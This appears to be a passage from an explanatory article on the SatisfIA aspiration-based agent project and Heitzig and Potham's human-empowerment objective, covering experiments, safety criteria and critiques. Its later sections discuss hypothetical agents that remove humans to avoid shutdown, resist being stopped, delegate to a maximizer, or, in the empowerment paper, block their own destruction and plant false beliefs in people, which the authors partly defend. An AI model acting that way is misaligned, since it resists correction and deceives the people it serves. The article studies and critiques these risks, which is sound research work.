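| Aspiration rescaling (AR) | Three sets of values at the same time | Starts with an overall target and rescales it after each step |
| Combined method (LRAR) | Two separate LRA agents, one with a low λ and one with a high λ | Rescales an overall target between the values of the two agents |

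Another intern proved that the table version of LRA settles on stable values for every λ. But λ is not a target for the whole task, and the return it produces depends on the environment. AR was meant to solve this problem. It needs three sets of values because an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot calculate the upper and lower bounds from its ordinary values. Dumas and Heitzig tried LRAR only at the end of the internship. LRAR's advantages are that its two agents learn independently and that users can change the target without retraining them.

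Dumas tested the variants in three small environments. In the first, the agent repeatedly chose between slot-machine arms with noisy payouts. In the second, a simulated boat race, it earned 3 points for crossing an arrow tile in the right direction and lost 1 point for any other move. The third was an empty room where the agent earned more the sooner it reached the exit. Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy earned 1 and generally averaged the results over ten training runs, with 100 evaluations of each.

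For LRA, the return rose linearly with λ on the slot machines but looked quadratic in the boat race, as in the small example where the agent earned 20λ². It also looked quadratic in the empty room, except for a drop at λ = 1, where the agent should simply maximize. Ordinary deep Q-learning was already unstable there, so aspirations were not the only problem.

AR was less stable than subtracting each reward from the target. On the slot machines, the agent's early estimates of what it could achieve were too low. A modified update corrected this, but the agent then began each episode by maximizing, overshot its target, and later learned to avoid rewards near the end of the episode to compensate. When Dumas blended the two rules, the agent performed well only if the blend was mostly subtraction.

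However, these tests were not a fair trial of rescaling, because its main advantage appears when state transitions are random, and in these three environments they were deterministic. The tests could therefore show its drawbacks but little of its benefit.

The results for LRAR suggest that inaccurate values are a major cause of its poor performance. After 100,000 training steps in the boat race and on the slot machines, both underlying agents had settled on their final policies but still underestimated their returns. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction, but LRAR still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suggests, without testing it, that one agent had mostly learned about standing in a corner and the other about walking to the exit, so their values came from different parts of the room.

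A maximizer that underestimated every return by 20% would still find the best action, but an agent with a target of 0.4 that made the same error would choose actions that earn 0.5. Dumas concluded that the implementation was too unstable to be a viable alternative to maximizing agents. An agent that plans with a known model avoids this problem because it can calculate the values exactly.

### Returning to learning

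Other researchers have built learning agents that work towards a target. The SatisfIA team considered Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, the existing method closest to its own. It is a neural network that learns from recorded episodes which actions tend to accompany a given return, and a user can then request a particular return. After each step, it lowers the target return by the reward it has just received, as in the simpler of Dumas's two updates. It has no guarantee like the one for SatisfIA's planner.

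Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, also prioritize reaching an aspiration level over maximizing the expected return. Their agent adjusts how much it explores based on how well it is meeting its target. They wanted to make exploration and learning more efficient, whereas SatisfIA is mainly concerned with the harm that maximizing might do.

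Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the values of the reference policies instead of calculating them from a known model. They write that this looks viable from preliminary experiments with a single metric, but they give no figures. Their claim is compatible with Dumas's disappointing results, because learning the values of a few fixed policies separately should be easier than learning three sets of values that keep affecting one another. The learned values would still have to be accurate, and the paper reports no learning experiments with several metrics.

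The team also hopes that its approach will need less learning than a 2019 method for convex targets by Sobhan Miryoosefi and colleagues. That method appears to need up to about 1/ε² rounds of learning to bring the error below ε, or roughly 10,000 rounds for an error of 0.01. If the conjecture about reference policies is right, SatisfIA's method might need only about five rounds for two metrics. But the figure of 10,000 is an upper bound, while the figure of five is an unproven average, and the comparison leaves out the errors that would remain in the learned values after each of SatisfIA's rounds.

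## Does giving up maximization make the agent safer?

SatisfIA's case for safety depends on the agent having many ways to meet its target. A maximizer has almost no choice, because an objective usually has one best policy or a few that hardly differ. Many policies can average 21 apples, and the agent can choose among them using safety criteria, which are formulas that score how risky an action looks. The mathematics shows that many such policies exist, but not that a formula can distinguish the harmless ones from the rest.

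### Choosing softly

In Algorithm 1, the agent uses the criteria to pick its under-achieving and over-achieving actions. Heitzig recommends drawing each action at random with a probability proportional to exp(−β · L), where L is the action's risk score and β sets how strongly the agent favors low scores. He advises against always picking the actions with the lowest risk scores because any list of criteria will probably omit something, so an agent that strictly minimized a combined risk score would again be optimizing a misspecified function.

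If nobody knows a good value for β, the agent can fix the odds between its most and least likely actions instead. It sets β = η / (Lmax − Lmin), which makes the odds e^η to one. Suppose three actions score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and η is 2. Then β is 5, and the agent picks them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Because the choice is soft, the agent can still take a bad action. If the third action were a disaster and the agent faced the same choice 20 times, it would have about an 85% chance of taking that action at least once. The chance is the same whether the worst action is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the best, because the formula rescales the scores. Heitzig also suggests filtering, which reduces this risk. The agent first discards every action that does badly on one criterion, for example by keeping only those with scores in the lowest tenth of the range, and then draws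 at random from the rest.

Filtering also limits trade-offs between criteria. If an agent averages two scores, an action with a perfect 0 on one and the worst possible 1 on the other gets a tolerable 0.5. An agent that judges each action by its worst score gives the same action a 1. Heitzig proposes a formula from economics that can be set anywhere between these two rules.

Some criteria concern performance instead of safety. A user may want the Total to vary little from trip to trip, so Heitzig's simplest performance criterion penalizes actions whose action-aspiration lies far from the state-aspiration:

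SDA = (action-aspiration − state-aspiration)² / (Vmax − Vmin)²

The penalty can favor a plan with a more variable outcome, even on the shopping trip. With a target of 2.5 apples, taking the bus gets the best possible score, 0, because it keeps the target unchanged, while walking gets 0.007 and staying at home 0.17. But the number of apples has a standard deviation of 2.1 under the bus plan and only 1.1 under a mix of walking and staying at home. The penalty covers only one step ahead, so it leaves out the uncertainty of the bus ride.

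Dima and colleagues give a formula for variance that accounts for steps further ahead. It works backwards through the task to find the expected square of the remaining Total, then subtracts the square of the expected Total. The bus has a variance of 4.25. Walking and staying each have none, but mixing the two adds a variance of 1.25.

### Fourteen apples in seven days

Heitzig tried two simple safety criteria on a small example, worked out by hand. An agent has a week to come home with 14 apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six, so harvesting two a day would be enough. The criteria are meant to keep the agent away from extreme actions. Heitzig had the agent minimize them strictly to see which actions this would produce.

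One criterion penalizes extreme targets. It is 0 if the action-aspiration lies in the middle of the action's feasibility interval and 1 if it lies at either end. The other penalizes extreme steps and does the same for the day's expected Delta, compared with the smallest and largest Deltas available. If the agent still needs e apples, harvests a today and has n days left afterwards, the penalties are

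target penalty = ((e − a) / 6n)²

step penalty = (a / 6)²

as long as the remaining target is still reachable.

| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Target penalty | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Step penalty | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, as Heitzig posted it | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 or 1 a day up to 14 |
| Sum of both, recalculated | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

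Used alone, the target penalty and the step penalty each produce the extreme actions they were supposed to prevent. The target penalty makes the agent rush to finish, because a small remaining target counts as moderate. Under the step penalty, the agent does nothing until it has to harvest at full speed.

Heitzig reported that adding the penalties did not help either, since the agent would still harvest six apples on the first day. But his calculation compares 8² + 6² = 100 for six apples with 9² + 5² = 106 for five, which leaves out the denominators in his definitions. With the denominators included, harvesting six on the first day scores (8/36)² + (6/6)² = 1.05, harvesting one scores 0.158 and harvesting none scores lowest, at 0.151, so the agent starts by harvesting nothing. It never reaches the limit of six, though it leaves nine of the 14 apples for the last two days.

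After the correction, the combined criterion does better than Heitzig thought, but it still does poorly with a harder target. Four or five apples a day would be enough to reach 30, but the same formula gives 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Heitzig blamed the failures on criteria that look only one step ahead, and that explanation still fits the corrected result.

### Looking further ahead

The disordering potential is the most developed of the farsighted criteria. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down in the worst way. An agent that avoids situations with a high disordering potential should do less damage if it fails. Dima and colleagues also loosely relate the idea to power seeking.

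The measure is Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for a random choice among four equally likely outcomes. The agent again works backwards from the end of the task, where the potential H is zero:

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [−log₂ P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log₂ Σ 2^H(s, a)

The first line sums over the possible next states. It gives the uncertainty about which state will follow an action, plus the disorder still possible afterwards. The second line sums over the available actions and gives the disorder the agent could cause by choosing its actions as unpredictably as possible.

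At the market, the butler can buy one pack or two, so the potential is 1 bit. Walking there also has a potential of 1 bit, and staying at home has none. Taking the bus has a potential of 1.58 bits, made up of 0.92 bits from its uncertain arrival and two thirds of the 1 bit at the market. At home, before the butler chooses, the potential is log₂(1 + 2 + 3), or 2.58 bits. This corresponds to six equally likely courses of events: staying, walking and buying either amount, and taking the bus and buying either amount or arriving late. The butler calculates the policy that would make all six equally likely, but does not follow it. It uses the potentials to favor staying over walking and walking over the bus.

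The criterion treats all unpredictability alike, whether or not it is dangerous. A butler that can shuffle a pack of cards has a potential of about 226 bits, while one that can only choose whether to leave the gas on has 1 bit. The recursion also doesn't quite match the definition, which concerns only the sequence of states. If two buttons do the same thing, the choice between them adds one bit to H but doesn't make the world less predictable.

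Dima and colleagues also propose penalizing deviation from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. The penalty for each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of taking the action to the default policy's probability, and the agent adds up the expected penalties over the rest of the task. The agent compares actions before it has settled its own probabilities, so it uses a rough estimate of them, such as one third for a single metric. An action that people take a third of the time then has a penalty of zero, while one they take once in a thousand times has a penalty of about 5.8. Like a quantilizer, the agent needs good data on ordinary behavior.

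A third proposal, which Heitzig sketched in April 2024, scores the expected distance between the world's state at the start and at the end. Someone must first decide how to measure that distance, for example whether a broken vase counts for more than a moved chair, so the score still depends on human values.

None of the project's published experiments tested whether any of these criteria reduces harm. The apple example tested only the one-step criteria, and Dima and colleagues define the farsighted ones but don't report testing them.

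### Conflict and power

A LessWrong reader who praised the project objected that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximization. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still come into deadly conflict with humanity. If people would shut it down once they learned of its goal, removing them might be the surest way to get the paperclips.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said the team had not presented aspirations as a complete solution. In his view, an AI system's goals come from tasks that authorized people give it, so a conflict between the system and humanity is ultimately a conflict between humans. He thought the system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips because this would probably interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggested that a human jury might have to approve each plan, as in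 a proposal by the researcher known as davidad. He expected that nearly all the goals such a jury accepted would be aspiration-type.

This reply relies on parts that the project did not build. Refusing excessive tasks would also not be enough, because the reader's point applies to the means as well as the goal. An agent could harm people who got in the way of a modest task. A jury that examines plans could catch this if it understood the plans.

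Another reader pointed to AI safety researcher Alex Turner's argument that satisficers, like maximizers, tend to seek power even if they don't value it for its own sake. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, another keeps three other outcomes open, and someone assigns values to the four outcomes in every possible order. In three quarters of these cases, the best outcome is among the three, so a maximizer prefers the action that keeps them open. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes also ends up with one of those three in three quarters of the cases on average.

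Heitzig accepted that the argument applies to quantilizers and satisficers, but he thought it assumed a random choice among policies, whereas SatisfIA's agent would use explicit safety criteria. He had also seen no formal proof of Turner's broader claim that no scheme based on expected utility escapes the problem. He worried that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to be safe. Dima and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a useful safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

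If Heitzig is right about this, the safety of the design depends heavily on criteria that nobody has tested. It also depends on the target. Suppose people stop the butler on half of its trips, so that it averages at most three apples unless it resists. It can meet a target of 2.5 without resisting. But to meet a target of four, it must prevent people from stopping it on at least some trips, whatever safety criteria it uses.

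The agent could also meet a moderate target by getting another system to maximize. A butler told to bring 2.5 apples on average could, on five trips out of twelve, run a program that buys as many apples as possible, up to six. A footnote to the *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* suggests an additional rule against causing other agents to maximize, but the team did not develop it. Such a rule would have to specify when an agent counts as the cause of what another system does, which is much harder to write into a decision algorithm than a ban on the agent's own maximizing.

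### Reception

The posts drew modest attention. By May 2025, Heitzig's author page showed these figures:

| Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning post (October 2023) | 38 | 5 |
| Call for volunteers (November 2023) | 12 | 0 |
| Informal introduction (April 2024) | 44 | 4 |
| Formal framework and basic algorithm (April 2024) | 18 | 2 |
| Performance and safety criteria (April 2024) | 10 | 0 |
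| Outlook (April 2024) | 13 | 3 |
| Appendix on misaligned optimization (July 2024) | 6 | 0 |

The introduction, which contains no results, got the most points. The case for safety depends mainly on the post on safety criteria, which got no comments, so the mistake in the apple example could easily have gone unnoticed.

The series also stopped early. Heitzig had announced a post with simple environments for testing the safety criteria, then posts on more sophisticated criteria, and the team planned to replace the *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* with one or more longer posts. The index page, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, still describes the series as ongoing but lists only the four posts of April 2024 and the appendix. The August 2024 paper covers some of the missing material, including the treatment of several metrics and the formula for the disordering potential,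 but not the tests.

### From limiting the agent to empowering people

In his reply to the argument about power, Heitzig said the team was looking for ways to measure how much control an agent has. His later work instead measures how much power humans have and makes that the agent's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that tries to keep people able to attain many different goals, rather than trying to learn what they want. Heitzig wrote the paper with Ram Potham, an independent researcher, and also started an AI Safety Camp project on the idea.

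A person's power in a given situation is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, has four goals with a probability of ½ each. Since 4 · ¼ = 1, their power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards the robot for making people's options reliable.

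The robot combines the power of several people by adding up 2^−W for each of them, and it tries to keep the sum small. A person with no power adds 1, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 3 bits adds ⅛. Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1, and taking away one person's bit raises the sum above 1 however much power the other person gains.

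But the protection fails with three people. With 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the sum is 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the robot counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general condition. With an inequality parameter ξ, which is 1 in this example, gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people cannot make up for the loss. Raising ξ to 3 extends the protection to seven beneficiaries, but a large population would need a much higher value.

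The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. The robot was not told which square the person wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior without information about the person's goal, but it could not test the protection against inequality because it involved only one person.

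The 2026 paper derives the formulas from explicit axioms and analyzes several simple situations. In one, the robot waits for confirmation before it obeys. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and values a result 1% less for each step of delay, the best rule is to obey after one order and one confirmation. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from about 89% to 96%.

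A less reassuring result is that the robot scores highest on the formula when it offers the person about e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 3, this means 19 options, and the person then picks the one they want only about 53% of the time. With two options, they would succeed about 95% of the time, but offering 19 scores higher because it makes so many more goals achievable.

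Heitzig and Potham also expect behavior that many safety researchers would find worrying. The robot would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham argue that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But this defense depends on the formula being right, and they expect it to miss important aspects of power.

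For that reason, the robot maximizes only softly, choosing actions at random but favoring those expected to give humans more power. In the gridworld, the parameter that sets the strength of this preference was 5, so one more bit of long-term power made an action 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham keep the older project's caution about imperfect formulas, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete objectives, which also supported the case for aspirations.

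The robot in the 2026 paper partly departs from SatisfIA's earlier leading hypothesis, which ruled out maximizing any function of the world's state or history. Long-term human power is such a function. The robot may not count as a maximizer under SatisfIA's definition, because it does not simply output the best action it finds. But its objective has no upper target, and its behavior approaches full maximization as the preference parameter grows. The 2026 paper does not cite the SatisfIA work or discuss this change.

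A design closer to SatisfIA would use human power as a constraint. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham mention this option, for example requiring that long-term human power never fall below its initial level while the agent pursues something else. They note that such a requirement might be impossible to meet, and they analyze only robots that pursue human power itself. SatisfIA's algorithms also could not directly use the measure of human power as another evaluation metric. They need Deltas that the world model fixes in advance, but how much power people have in a given state depends on what the robot will do next.
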